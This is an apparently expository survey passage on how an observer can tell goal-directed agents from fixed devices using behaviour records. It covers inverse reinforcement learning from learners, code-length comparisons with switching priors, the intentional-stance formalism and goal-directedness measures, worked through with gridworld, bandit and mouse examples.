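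*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for hand-picked features and uses only trajectories of states and actions. It assumes that the learner uses REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely, and that the observer knows its small learning rate. The update in the two-armed example is a simple case of REINFORCE. If x rises by 0.294 after the learner chooses A with probability 0.706, the observer divides the change by the learning rate, 1, times (1 − 0.706) and gets a reward of 1. If the observer didn't know the learning rate, a rate of 2 and a reward of one half would fit equally well.

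The main obstacle is that each episode comes from a slightly different policy and is too short to reveal it. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore group consecutive episodes into bundles and fit one policy to each. They then train a neural network to find rewards that explain the changes between bundles. A larger bundle reduces sampling noise but mixes more policies together. Their bound on the expected squared error in estimating the first policy of a bundle reflects both effects:

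4γ(B − 1)c/(1 − γ) + 4 ln(|Π|/δ)/(BT) + 2c²(B − 1)²

Here B is the number of episodes in the bundle, T is the number of steps per episode, and c is the largest difference between consecutive policies. |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and δ sets the probability that the bound fails.

Their experiment used 5,000 episodes of 15 steps in a 7-by-7 grid, divided into 333 bundles of about 15 episodes. A policy trained on the recovered reward earned 57.8 on average, against 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The observer could recover the rough shape of the reward from the first 750 episodes alone. Its estimates were least certain for squares the learner rarely visited, such as the bottom left corner.

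The bound does little to explain this success. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.999, the bound's first term is about 56,000 × c. The squared error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if consecutive policies differ by less than about 0.00002. The result also depended on the network the observer used to imitate the learner. The average fell to 46.9 when that network had 32 hidden units instead of the learner's 16.

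### Learning before and after behaviour settles

Recent methods come closer to using the full likelihood. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) studies several learners whose payoffs depend on one another's actions, as when drivers pay a congestion charge. The observer proposes a payoff rule and calculates what each learner would have earned from every available action. These payoffs update a running score for each action, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next step. The log-likelihood is the sum of the log probabilities of all the recorded actions.

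The method adjusts the payoff rule to make this total as large as possible, minus a penalty for implausible rules. The penalty has the same role as −ln w(u) in the agent's code length. Unlike LOGEL, the method differentiates through the learning process directly, using shorter stretches of the record when it is long. An and Du report that it recovered differences between payoffs in simulations, including some with a hundred participants. The observer still has to specify how the participants learn.

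An and Du argue that behaviour before a stable pattern forms is more informative than the pattern itself, because different payoff rules can lead to the same pattern. If the two-armed learner has chosen A for a long time, it may be that only A gives a reward, or that both arms do and the learner happened to start with A. An observer might have been able to tell which from its early choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) addresses the related problem of recovering, from imperfect demonstrations alone, the set of rewards that would make the demonstrator's intended policy optimal.

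Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, had already quantified the value of exploration for bandits by proving a limit on how accurately any observer can estimate an arm's average reward from a learner's choices. The smallest guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the expected number of times the learner pulls the arm. Halving this error therefore takes four times as many pulls. An efficient learner pulls a bad arm only about ln T times in T steps, so getting four times as many pulls of that arm means raising the number of steps to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

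Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, avoid this limit by focusing on the learner's current reward estimates, which may differ from the arms' true rewards. They study learners that choose an arm more often when its estimated reward is higher or more uncertain. The uncertainty depends only on the number of pulls and the learner's starting assumptions, which the observer must know. The observer can therefore infer the differences between the learner's estimates from its choice probabilities, without seeing any rewards.

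This works well only while the learner is exploring. If a learner from this family uses the normal distribution and has the same uncertainty σ about two arms, the difference between its estimates is 2σ × Φ⁻¹(P(A)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the observer knows only that P(A) is between 0.495 and 0.505, the difference is between −0.025σ and 0.025σ. If P(A) is between 0.985 and 0.995, the difference is between 4.3σ and 5.2σ, a range about 16 times as wide. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the learner picks an arm other than its eventual favourite and still has a reasonable chance of picking either. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves both guarantees and impossibility results for broader classes of learners.

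### Ascribing an algorithm instead of a goal

A proposal on an online forum goes further and lets the observer ascribe an algorithm to a system, with or without a goal. The observer chooses a type of algorithm, fits its settings and measures how well it predicts the system. For example, the observer could model a bacterium as climbing a chemical gradient by small trial steps, without claiming that it carries out this calculation internally. The system then counts as agent-like to the extent that an algorithm the observer considers agent-like predicts it well.

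This would let the observer compare learning rules directly, including those that have no goal. The period the record covers would also matter more. In the discussion of the proposal, one participant argued that AlphaGo is a sort of agent together with its training loop, but not when disconnected from it. If the record covers the whole training run, a learning rule could explain thousands of early mistakes that the goal alone would leave as exceptions. The rule adds nothing to a description of the finished policy network, because the weights no longer change.

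## Fourth view: the verdict belongs to the observer

On the fourth view, the observer decides whether to describe a system as an agent or a device. Behaviour alone cannot settle the choice, because every system fits some description of each kind. If the policy changes, the observer has more to decide, such as when to start watching and which differences between early and late behaviour count as a change.

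### Goals as success conditions

Simon McGregor, timorl and Nathaniel Virgo express this position mathematically in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* and *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. They describe a system only by its inputs and outputs. At each step the system has probabilities for its next output. Once the observer knows that output and the input that came with it, there are new probabilities for the system's later behaviour. McGregor and colleagues treat that later behaviour as a new system that the old one has evolved into. This happens at every step, for both a thermostat and a rat in a maze, so the framework does not distinguish between stationary and non-stationary processes.

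In this framework, a goal is a success condition attached to an environment. The environment receives actions and returns inputs, and at any step it may also produce a success that the system cannot perceive. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher probability of at least one success. If a system's policy is optimal, an observer may treat the system as wanting that success and believing that it is in that environment, whatever its real surroundings are. In the gridworld test, by contrast, the observer fixes the map and varies only the goal.

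McGregor and colleagues also assume that this observer knows how the system would respond to any inputs over any number of trials, which is far more than a single record provides. An experimenter would have to reset a learner before every trial to collect such data, because each trial changes it.

### Every deterministic policy has a goal that fits it alone

Their first result is that a policy is deterministic exactly when some environment and success condition make it the only optimal policy. The proof constructs an environment to fit the policy. For example, suppose the policy is a triangle's rule of turning right at every wall. Each step brings success with probability 3/4 as long as the triangle has always followed the rule, but success becomes impossible after it first breaks it. Every possible input occurs with some probability, so an optimal policy must follow the rule in every situation.

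A triangle that always follows the rule eventually succeeds with probability 1. One that is certain to break it at step n has only n chances to succeed, so it fails with probability (1/4)^n. That is 1/4 if it breaks the rule at the first step and 1/1,024 if it does so at the fifth. The probability of failure shrinks quickly as n grows but never reaches zero, so always following the rule is the only optimal policy.

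A random policy cannot be the only optimal policy. If the triangle tosses a coin at a junction, its chance of success is the average of its chances if it always went left there and if it always went right, so at least one of those fixed choices does at least as well as the coin. A random policy can still tie for best, as every policy does in an environment where success never occurs.

Because a policy is defined over whole histories, the first result also applies to a deterministic learner, a reflex that weakens with repetition and a program that rewrites itself. Each is the single best policy for some goal, so neither steady improvement nor a sudden switch shows that a system is an agent. McGregor and colleagues describe the result as a kind of no-go theorem and present it as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues' test. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* they doubt that "agents and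 non-agents can in principle be distinguished in this way".

However, the result concerns which goals fit, not how briefly an observer can state them. The goal constructed for the triangle contains the triangle's entire rule. Specifying one of the gridworld's 4^24 tables takes 24 × ln 4, or 33.3 nats, whether the observer presents it as a device or as the content of a goal, so such a goal gives the agent hypothesis no real advantage. McGregor and colleagues suspect that explaining a real agent by such a goal would rarely be useful. Their framework cannot yet rank the goals that fit, but they think limits on memory and computation may provide a way to do so.

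### An unchanged policy can seem to have a new goal

The second result concerns the next step. Suppose a system's first step succeeds with probability 0.9. If it succeeds, the environment moves to state X, where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, the environment moves to state Y, where action B would bring a first success. The system cannot tell X from Y. A second success adds nothing, so the system should choose B, which raises its overall chance of success to 1, while A leaves it at 0.9.

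Suppose an observer starts watching at the second step, knows these odds and assumes that the system wants a success from then on. Action A would succeed with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, so choosing B looks like a mistake. The policy hasn't changed, but to explain the choice, the observer has to ascribe to the system either a false certainty that it is in Y or a different goal, such as a liking for B.

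McGregor and colleagues prove in general that if a policy is optimal for one environment, what remains of it after a step is optimal for an updated environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, but it conditions on the assumption that no success has occurred yet, even if one has, as well as on the system's action and input. They call this value-laden filtering. An observer can avoid the extra assumption by defining the goal from the outset so that success can happen only once. Under that definition, the system in the example believes that it is probably in X, where it has nothing left to gain. Both accounts fit the same behaviour, so even the beliefs that the system seems to hold after one step depend on how the observer defined the goal.

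Neither result holds for every system with limited memory. In their version of the absent-minded driver problem, a driver wants to leave a motorway at the second exit but cannot remember having passed any. The driver must therefore turn off with the same probability p at every exit. Success means continuing once and then turning, which has probability p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, so tossing a fair coin is the only optimal policy for a driver without memory. But a driver who nearly always turned would do better after the first exit. An observer who starts watching there sees the driver miss the correct exit half the time. The driver has not changed, and the original goal fully explains the behaviour to an observer who watches from the start.

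### The choices behind a verdict

Abel and colleagues make a broader argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, starting from a definition of agency with four conditions: a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a commitment the observer has to make first, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

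An observer can draw the boundary around a person holding a stick to include the stick or leave it out. Whether something is the source of its own actions depends on which causal variables the observer picks. As for goals, a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C could have that as its goal, and a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Adaptation depends on which changes count. A policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule does. The choice of which changes count can decide the verdict on a learner such as the rat in the maze, which adapts relative to a set of fixed routes but not relative to a single rule that includes its memory.

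Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They propose defining reference frames mathematically, proving that agency depends on them, and comparing principles for choosing one, such as predictive power. A measurement that depends on a frame can still be useful. A passenger has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, but both are definite, and a simple rule converts one into the other. Abel and colleagues offer no such rule for agency.

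They also call the choice of frame arbitrary. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, reject that claim for their own, related notion of interpretation. They study systems that keep themselves and their surroundings within a set of acceptable states, as a thermostat keeps a room warm. They prove that an observer can interpret any such system as having beliefs about its environment that update consistently with its inputs. The observer chooses the boundary, the goal and how the system is assumed to achieve it, but the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real.

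A doorstop satisfies the theorem too, but it has only one state, so the belief ascribed to it never changes, and Virgo and colleagues see little reason to take the interpretation seriously. Ascribed beliefs are more useful to the observer when they vary with the system's state, as a detective's beliefs change with every clue, because they can then explain differences in what the system does. Virgo and colleagues suggest two ways of reducing the observer's role: studying all possible choices together, or scoring them against one another. Code length is one possible score.

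### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise, among others, a measure by MacDermott and colleagues that scores how well a system's decisions can be predicted by assuming it maximises some utility. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese. The mouse may want this cheese, any cheese, cheese right now or simply an end to its hunger, and these goals can predict the same moves.

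A second mouse makes the problem harder, because the best move for each now depends on what the other does. A mouse that walks away from the cheese might be bluffing or might have a poor sense of smell. The computation needed to find the best strategies grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

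Their question about how finely to specify a goal also affects what counts as a change of goal. Suppose the gridworld triangle heads for the blue balloon and then the green one. An observer can describe this as a switch between two goals, or as one permanent goal, "blue until step s, then green". Both descriptions have to specify two balloons and a time, so they have about the same code length, and the record gives no reason to prefer either.

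Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system does not help. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. These classifiers did no better than chance, which Rajcic and Søgaard attribute to the many different ways networks can implement the same goal. This is weak evidence, because they tried only one linear and one non-linear type of classifier on raw weights, and they acknowledge that the classifiers' limitations may explain the failure.

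Rajcic and Søgaard propose simulating several agents together and observing how their behaviour develops under different constraints. Researchers could then look for features such as persistence without first ascribing a goal. But before saying that a system persists in pursuing an outcome, someone still has to decide which outcomes count as the same. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that simulations can become outdated as the systems they model change. They do not object to using goal measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

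### How far a relative verdict can go

Orseau and colleagues accept much of this from the start. They write that every physical system can be described as either an agent or a device, and claim only a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. Many descriptions may fit a record, but an observer can still prefer a short one.

Differences in prior opinion often matter little. For the straight walk to the magenta balloon, the log odds in favor of the agent were +6.85 with even priors. An observer who began at 100 to 1 against the agent would subtract 4.61 nats and still give it a probability of 0.90.

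The class of changes can work in much the same way. When the triangle changed balloons midway, the log odds favoured the device (−27.66) if the agent had to keep one goal and the agent (+34.18) if it could switch. An observer who gives each of these agent descriptions half the weight gets about +33.5, only 0.69 nats less than if switching were assumed. The device would be favoured only if the observer gave goal switching a prior weight below about one in 700 trillion. Spreading the weight has limits, since an observer can only include kinds of change that are on the list, and an unlimited device class caps the odds for the agent.

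The time window is harder to handle. The two-armed learner from the third view chose B, A, A, B, A, A, A and then A ten more times. Suppose one observer sees all 17 choices and another sees only the last ten. Both compare a learner, whose goal may be either arm, with a device that chooses A with some unknown fixed probability. Both know the learning rule and its rate, and assume the learner has no preference when the recording begins.

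| Record | Learner (nats) | Device (nats) | Log odds | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 choices | 5.74 | 7.80 | +2.06 | 0.89 |
| Last ten choices | 3.39 | 2.40 | −0.99 | 0.27 |

The second observer assumes the wrong starting preference, but correcting it would not recover the evidence from the early choices. Even with the true preference, the last ten choices favour the goal "only A pays" over "only B pays" by just 0.70 nats, compared with 14 for the full record. The observer also can't make up for the missing choices by adjusting a prior, because they are data, not a hypothesis.

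An observer who has the whole record can at least be required to account for all of it. Suppose the behaviour of the earlier system favours the agent by 0.3 nats per step for 100 steps and then the device by 0.2 nats per step, this time for 200 steps. The log odds for the agent range from −40 to +30, depending on the window. With the falling switching rate, describing the system as an agent for 100 steps and a device afterwards adds at most 11.7 nats for the choice of hypotheses and the switch. This description is still at least 18.3 nats shorter than "device throughout" and 28.3 nats shorter than "agent throughout".

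## Whether the agent and the device are given the same freedom to change

Orseau and colleagues let the agent's goal switch when the gridworld triangle changed balloons midway, but kept the device as one fixed table. Letting the goal switch moved the log odds from −27.7 to +34.2. This shows that a goal-switching agent describes the walk better than a fixed device does, but not how well a device whose habits can switch would describe it.

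### What a fair rerun would need

A rerun would use the same recorded moves and let the device change under the same penalty as the agent. Because the device class has too many tables to list, the observer would restart the device mixture at each possible changepoint, as in the second view.

The other walks need rescoring too. Orseau and colleagues used the switching prior only for the walk with the change of goal, because it made little difference for the others. That holds for the agent side, but a device that can change its habits halfway might describe the long detour to the blue balloon much better than a fixed one.

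The agent's code for the two-balloon walk would probably still be shorter than the device's if the device were allowed to change. The agent's code is 30.3 nats long and the fixed device's is 64.5, so changing would have to shorten the device's code by more than 34 nats. The device needed 18.2 nats to encode the straight walk to the magenta balloon, which is about as simple as a purposeful walk can be. If a fresh device needs about as much for each half of the two-balloon walk, the total is 36.3 nats, before adding the nats needed to encode the changepoint. This is a guess, and nobody seems to have published a rerun that checks it.

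### Ten cues and two actions

A smaller example lets us calculate every case exactly. Suppose a system sees one of ten cues at each step and responds with one of two actions. Each cue appears 20 times in 200 steps, ten times in each half. The observer considers four goals, each of which makes one action right for each cue. Under the true goal, the system is right five times out of ten on every cue in the first 100 steps. In the last 100 steps, it is right 95 times and makes each of its five errors on a different cue.

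The agent hypothesis has one goal and one error rate for all the cues. The device hypothesis has no goal and a separate probability for each cue. With a uniform prior on an unknown rate, b right actions in n steps take

ln(n + 1) + ln C(n, b)

nats, and this formula serves both sides.

For the fixed agent, naming one of four goals takes ln 4 = 1.39 nats. The system is right 145 times in 200, and recording which times takes ln 201 + ln C(200, 145) = 5.30 + 114.87 nats. The total is 121.6 nats.

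For the fixed device, each of five cues has 15 right actions out of 20 and takes ln 21 + ln C(20, 15) = 12.69 nats. Each of the five cues with a late error has 14 right actions out of 20 and takes 13.61 nats. The total is 131.5 nats.

An agent that may change once keeps its goal but gets a new error rate at the changepoint. Specifying the goal takes 1.39 nats, and specifying the position of the changepoint takes ln 200 = 5.30 nats. The first half takes ln 101 + ln C(100, 50) = 71.40 nats, and the second half takes ln 101 + ln C(100, 5) = 22.75 nats. The total falls to 100.8 nats.

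A device that may change once also needs 5.30 nats for the changepoint, and it then learns all ten cues again. In the first half, each cue takes ln 11 + ln C(10, 5) = 7.93 nats, or 79.3 for all ten. In the second half, a cue without errors takes ln 11 = 2.40 nats and a cue with one error takes ln 11 + ln 10 = 4.70, which adds 35.5 for all ten. The total, including the changepoint, is 120.1 nats.

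All four descriptions compress the record, because each takes fewer than the 138.6 nats needed for blind guessing. The table gives the log odds, with the probability of "agent" in brackets.

| | Device fixed | Device may change once |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fixed | +10.0 (0.99995) | −1.5 (0.18) |
| Agent may change once | +30.7 (nearly 1) | +19.2 (nearly 1) |

The 200 actions are the same in every cell. An observer who lets only the agent change overstates the agent's lead by 11.5 nats compared with equal treatment, which multiplies the odds in the agent's favor by nearly 100,000. Letting only the device change puts the device ahead.

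The change shortens the agent's code by about 21 nats and the device's by about 11, although the device gains more in fit. If the best rates were known in advance, the split would shorten the device's code by 31.8 nats and the agent's by 28.5. But learning ten new probabilities adds 15.0 nats to the device's code, while learning one new error rate adds 2.4 to the agent's.

The size of the observer's penalty for a changepoint matters only when just one side may change. If both may, the penalty cancels and the lead stays at 19.2. The device's narrow win in the top right cell depends on a penalty below 6.8 nats. Under the falling switching rate from the second view, the penalty for a change after step 100 would be up to 9.9 nats, and at that maximum the fixed agent would lead by about 3.

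An observer who does not know whether the system changed can split the prior weight evenly between "no change" and "one change" for both the agent and the device. In the example, this adds almost exactly ln 2 to each code length, so the log odds remain +19.2.

### Mice described with and without goals

The closest thing to a fair rerun comes from neuroscience. Ke and colleagues compared SWIRL, their model of switching rewards, with switching models that have no rewards. They used data from mice wandering in an empty arena that offered no reward. Earlier software had sorted the movements into types such as grooming, sniffing and pausing. Ke and colleagues kept the nine most frequent types and merged repeats, which gave them 159 sequences of 300 items. Each model had to predict the next item.

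In the goal-free models, each hidden mode is a table of probabilities that one behaviour will follow another. In one of these models, the chance of changing mode also depends on the current behaviour. SWIRL gives each mode a reward map and derives the probabilities from it. Ke and colleagues fitted the models to 80% of the sequences, using two to five modes, and scored them on the rest. All four versions of SWIRL scored higher than both goal-free models. They take this as a sign that learning rewards helps explain the behaviour.

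Both sides could switch here, which makes the comparison fairer than the gridworld one. It is still hard to read as evidence for goals, because a reward map of this kind can reproduce any table whose entries are all above zero. Let π(a | s) be the table's probability that behaviour a follows behaviour s, and set the reward to

r(s, a) = α ln π(a | s)

where α is the constant that sets how random the choices are. SWIRL makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is its long-run value. With this reward, every situation has a future value of exactly zero, Q equals r, and the policy is the original table. The reward models therefore rule out nothing that a table with positive entries can do. Their higher scores must come from something else, such as the way the fitting procedure smooths the estimates or how the modes switch.

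The comparison also lacks a fixed device, which would naturally be a single table of transition probabilities. Ke and colleagues included a fixed agent, with a single reward map, and it scored −2.206. If that is an average per step in nats, it is no better than guessing uniformly among the nine types, which would score −2.197. Guessing among only the other eight would score better, at −2.08, because the researchers had merged repeats and so the type changes at every step.

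Other studies of switching goals compare one goal-based model with another. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* is one of these, but it includes a useful control. Its model, in which goals change abruptly, predicted a simulated agent better than a rival in which they drift smoothly. It was also ahead in the control, where both models had only one goal and nothing could change, so part of its lead came from a better way of computing rewards. The researchers also varied how freely the rival's rewards could drift at each step, with variance settings from 0.01 to 10, but this made little difference.

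A model also has too much freedom if its choice of goal can depend on the action it is meant to predict. In their gridworld and labyrinth tests, Sheng and colleagues feed the current state and the current action into the network that weighs the possible intentions. Suppose one intention always means "left" and another always means "right". A network given the current action can select the matching intention every time and assign a probability of 1 to any record, even one of coin tosses. Unless the held-out scores use only earlier actions to weigh the intentions, they are not code lengths and can't be compared with a device's code length.

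### A measure with random action as its baseline

A test can avoid arguments about the device by leaving it out. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a test, maximum entropy goal-directedness, which scores how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than uniform random choice does.

For a given utility function, the observer considers every level of competence, from always choosing the worst action to always choosing the best. At each level, the predicted policy is the most random one that achieves that expected utility. When there is a single decision, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β measures how consistently the system pursues the goal. The observer picks the β that predicts best and computes

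goal-directedness = average of [ln P_β(action) − ln(1/n)]

for n available actions, summed over the decisions if there are several. If the utility function is unknown, the observer takes the highest score over a class of them.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. With a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best-fitting β is ln 2, which predicts exactly 80%. The average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions, and so does one that always avoids it, because β can be negative.

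The measure was tested on a grid with a cliff along one edge, where wind sometimes pushes the system a square too far. The score fell towards zero as the share of random moves rose from 10% to 90%. It also fell when the goal region was made larger, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

The definition takes a policy as given. When the observer has only recorded trajectories, MacDermott and colleagues average over them, which gives a consistent estimate for "the policy generating the trajectories". If the policy changed during the recording, there is no single policy to estimate. The ten-cue learner's whole record has 145 right actions out of 200. When the record is pooled, the best β gives the right action a probability of 72.5%, and the score is 0.693 − 0.588, or about 0.105 nats per step. Scored separately, the first half gets 0 and the second 0.495, an average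 of 0.247. Over 200 steps, the total is 49.5 nats with separate scoring and 21.0 with pooling.

Pooling cannot raise the score above this average, because one β for the whole record cannot predict better than the best β for each part, and it can reduce the score to 0. Suppose a hungry mouse goes to the cheese for 100 trials, then is full and avoids it for the next 100. Scored separately, each half gets the maximum of 0.69. Over all 200 trials, the mouse goes to the cheese half the time, so the pooled record scores 0 for every utility function that depends only on getting the cheese.

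Splitting the record avoids this loss, but the observer has to subtract a penalty from the score for each cut, as in a switching prior. For the ten-cue learner, the penalty for one cut is ln 200, which reduces the score from 49.5 nats to 44.2, still more than twice the pooled score.

Even a correctly penalized score would not distinguish an agent from a device, because it compares the goal with uniform random action, which predicts behavior far less well than a table of habits does. On the pooled record, the true goal beats random choice by 21.0 nats, and the best-fitting table of ten probabilities beats it by 21.3. When the record is split in half, the figures are 49.5 and 53.1. The agent comes out ahead only if the score includes a penalty for learning the table's extra probabilities, which this measure omits.

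MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge related limits. Computing the measure requires running different policies in the environment, so a recording alone is not enough. The score also depends on which situations the system gets into, so a tiny edit can change it a lot. For example, two policies that differ only in their first move can end up in different places and have very different scores.

### What equal freedom should mean

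In the ten-cue example, allowing the agent and the device one changepoint each, with the same penalty, gives the agent one new parameter and the device ten. An observer might instead want to equalise the number of new parameters, which can be done in two ways.

One way to vary the comparison is to simplify the device. Orseau and colleagues introduce a device as a table that the system follows with occasional deviations, although their formula gives each context its own probabilities. If the device is instead a table of ten actions with one error rate, naming one of the 2^10 tables takes 6.93 nats, and everything else takes as many nats as it does for the agent. The agent then leads by ln 1024 − ln 4, or 5.5 nats, whether both sides are fixed or both may change. (Averaging over all the tables instead of naming one would cut the lead to 4.9 nats, because the opposite table with the opposite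 error rate fits equally well.) If only the agent may change, its lead grows to 26.3 nats, and if only the device may change, the device leads by 15.2. Letting only one side change therefore distorts this comparison even more than the original one.

The other way is to give the agent a separate error rate for each cue. The record then has exactly the same probability under every goal as under the device, because the uniform prior makes "right 15 times" and "wrong 15 times" equally probable. The log odds are zero for every possible record, so the test can no longer distinguish an agent from a device.

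Even when the agent and device hypotheses have the same number of parameters, one can therefore lead by 5.5 nats or not at all. Requiring equal numbers also works against the purpose of the test, which is to favour the agent hypothesis when it can describe the same behaviour with fewer parameters.

Requiring equal computing time is more reasonable when the agent model has to plan. In the gridworld test, the switching agent takes about 50 times as long to score as the fixed one, not counting the time needed to solve the maze for each goal. In the labyrinth study, longer memories improved SWIRL's held-out score further, but a run that remembered four places took two to three hours, compared with 15 to 30 minutes for one that remembered two, though the runs used different processors. A goal-free model given the same amount of time might also improve. In the ten-cue example, a limit on computing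 time would hardly matter, because trying every changepoint only requires counting right actions before and after each one.

Using the same switching prior on both sides is the best default of the three, because the penalty for switching cancels and any remaining difference comes from how much each hypothesis has to relearn. The observer must still decide what a switch can change. If the agent may switch goals but not error rates, as in the gridworld test, the ten-cue learner gains nothing from the option because its goal never changed. A device that can restart with the same penalty gains 11.5 nats. The score is therefore still −1.5, the same as when the observer lets only the device change, even though both sides have the same prior over changepoints.

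## Whether a goal can be told apart from a learning rule or a reflex

Suppose a mouse takes the left arm of a maze on every trial. It may want the cheese there, or it may always turn left. The methods of the third view would find a goal for it either way, because they assume the system has a goal and a known way of learning. Ramponi and colleagues, for example, assume the learner follows the gradient of its expected reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume much less about the learner and prove how much one can still infer from its actions.

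### Two kinds of learner and three kinds of error

In their setting, a learner acts for T steps and sees the reward for each action it takes. A predictor sees only the actions and estimates the rewards at every step. Their example is a film recommender whose user is still finding out which genres they like.

One of their two models is the no-regret learner. Over T steps, its regret compared with the best single action is at most f(T), which grows more slowly than T. If f(T) = √T, the regret over 10,000 steps is at most 100, or an average of 0.01 per step. The definition doesn't specify how the learner achieves this.

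The other model is a Boltzmann learner, which estimates the reward of every action and chooses each with probability proportional to e^(β × estimate). The estimates approach the true rewards, but β stays fixed. If there are two actions, A and B, with A worth 1 more than B, and β = 1, the learner ends up choosing A 73% of the time and B 27% of the time. However long it learns, it still earns an average of 0.27 less per step than it would by always choosing A, so it is not a no-regret learner.

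Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the predictor's error in three ways and sum each measure over all T steps. The first, the best-response distance, is the reward lost by acting on the predicted rewards. The second is the divergence between the Boltzmann policies for the predicted and the true rewards. The third and strictest is the largest error in the predicted reward of any action. A method succeeds if its total error grows more slowly than T.

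| Learner | Finding the best action | Matching the Boltzmann policy | Recovering all the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Possible, with error at most 1 + f(T) | Impossible in general | Impossible in general |
| Boltzmann | Conjectured | Conjectured | Possible, once the learner has tried every action |

The table covers the stateless case, where the learner always faces the same choice. The pattern is the same with several states, except that the bound in the first cell becomes the number of states plus f(T).

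The proof of the 1 + f(T) bound uses a predictor that needs no theory of the learner's goal. At each step, it assigns a reward of 1 to the learner's previous action and 0 to all others. Anyone who acts on this prediction copies the learner one step late, so they lose what the learner loses, plus at most 1 on the first step, when there is nothing to copy.

For the Boltzmann learner, the predictor treats the share of each action so far as the learner's final policy and infers the difference in reward from it. With two actions, the estimated difference is ln(share of A / share of B)/β. If the learner has chosen A 73 times in 100 and β = 1, the estimate is 0.99. The predictor needs the value of β, since β = 2 would halve the estimate.

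With probability at least 1 − δ, the error after t steps is at most

(2/(κβ)) × √(2 ln(2nt/δ)/t) + f(t)/(κt)

Here n is the number of actions, f(t) is an upper limit on the learner's total estimation error, and κ is the smallest probability of any action, either in the record so far or in the final policy. For the 73% learner with f(t) = √t and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1.2 after 1,000 steps, which is larger than the difference it is meant to measure, and 0.14 after 100,000 steps. If β = 5, the learner chooses B only 0.7% of the time, and the bound is still about 1.5 after 100,000 steps.

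The predictor can recover the rewards because the learner never stops making mistakes. Only the last term of the bound comes from learning, and it increases the error. The method ignores the order of the actions, so a device that chose A with a fixed probability of 0.73 would produce the same shares, and the formula would give it a reward difference too. The guarantee therefore applies only once the observer has assumed that there is a goal.

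The two open conjectures concern the Boltzmann policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect that some method keeps the total divergence to the order of β√(nT) in the stateless case, and to β√T times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions otherwise. They state that any bound f(T) on this divergence would give a bound of the same order on the best-response distance. Their proof as written seems to give only √(T × f(T)), which turns a √T bound into T^(3/4), a weaker bound that still grows more slowly than T.

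### A learner that never varies

The impossibility proof uses a learner that chooses A at every step. This learner has no regret if the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, if it is 1/2 for both, or if A's reward is at least as high as B's in any other way. The record is the same in every case, so the predictor has to make the same guess. A guess halfway between the two examples, 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, is wrong by 0.25 in either case. No method can do better in both cases, so the total error over 1,000 steps can reach at least 250.

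"Always A" is also just about the simplest device possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' example bears directly on whether the learner has a goal at all, though they do not ask that question. Take a record of 20 choices of A and the two-armed softmax learner from the third view. Each arm either gives a reward or does not, so there are four possible goals.

If A pays, the learner's code length is 3.43 nats whether or not B pays, because the learner never tries B. If A does not pay, it is 13.86 nats. Averaging the corresponding probabilities over the four goals gives a code length of 4.13 nats. A device that chooses A with some unknown fixed probability has a code length of ln 21, or 3.04 nats. The log odds are −1.08, so the probability of "agent" is 0.25. Further choices of A hardly change this probability, because both code lengths grow at nearly the same rate.

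### Exploration that reveals no payoffs

A learner that tries every option may reveal just as little. Guo and colleagues describe a learner that pulls arms at random for about T^(2/3) rounds and then commits to the arm with the best average. With T = 1,000, that is about 100 random pulls followed by 900 pulls of one arm. The learner has low regret, but its exploration doesn't depend on the payoffs, so an observer can tell which arm had the best average but not how far behind the others were.

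Successive arm elimination is more informative. This learner pulls the remaining arms in turn and drops one when its average falls behind the leader's by twice a confidence margin. The margin shrinks with more pulls, and in the version with the least exploration it is √(2 ln T/m) after m pulls of each arm. An observer who knows the rule can therefore use the time at which the learner drops an arm to estimate how much worse that arm is than the leader. With T = 10,000, an arm dropped after 500 pulls is worse by about 0.38, and one dropped after 2,000 pulls by about 0.19.

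But another learner could produce an identical record by alternating between the two arms for 500 pulls each on a fixed schedule, then committing to the one that did better. An observer who assumes the elimination rule would infer a difference of 0.38 from this record, but one who assumes the schedule could infer only that A did better. The observer therefore has to decide which learning rule produced the record before inferring the size of the difference. Even an observer who knows that the learner uses elimination can recover the differences only up to a common factor without knowing the constant in its margin.

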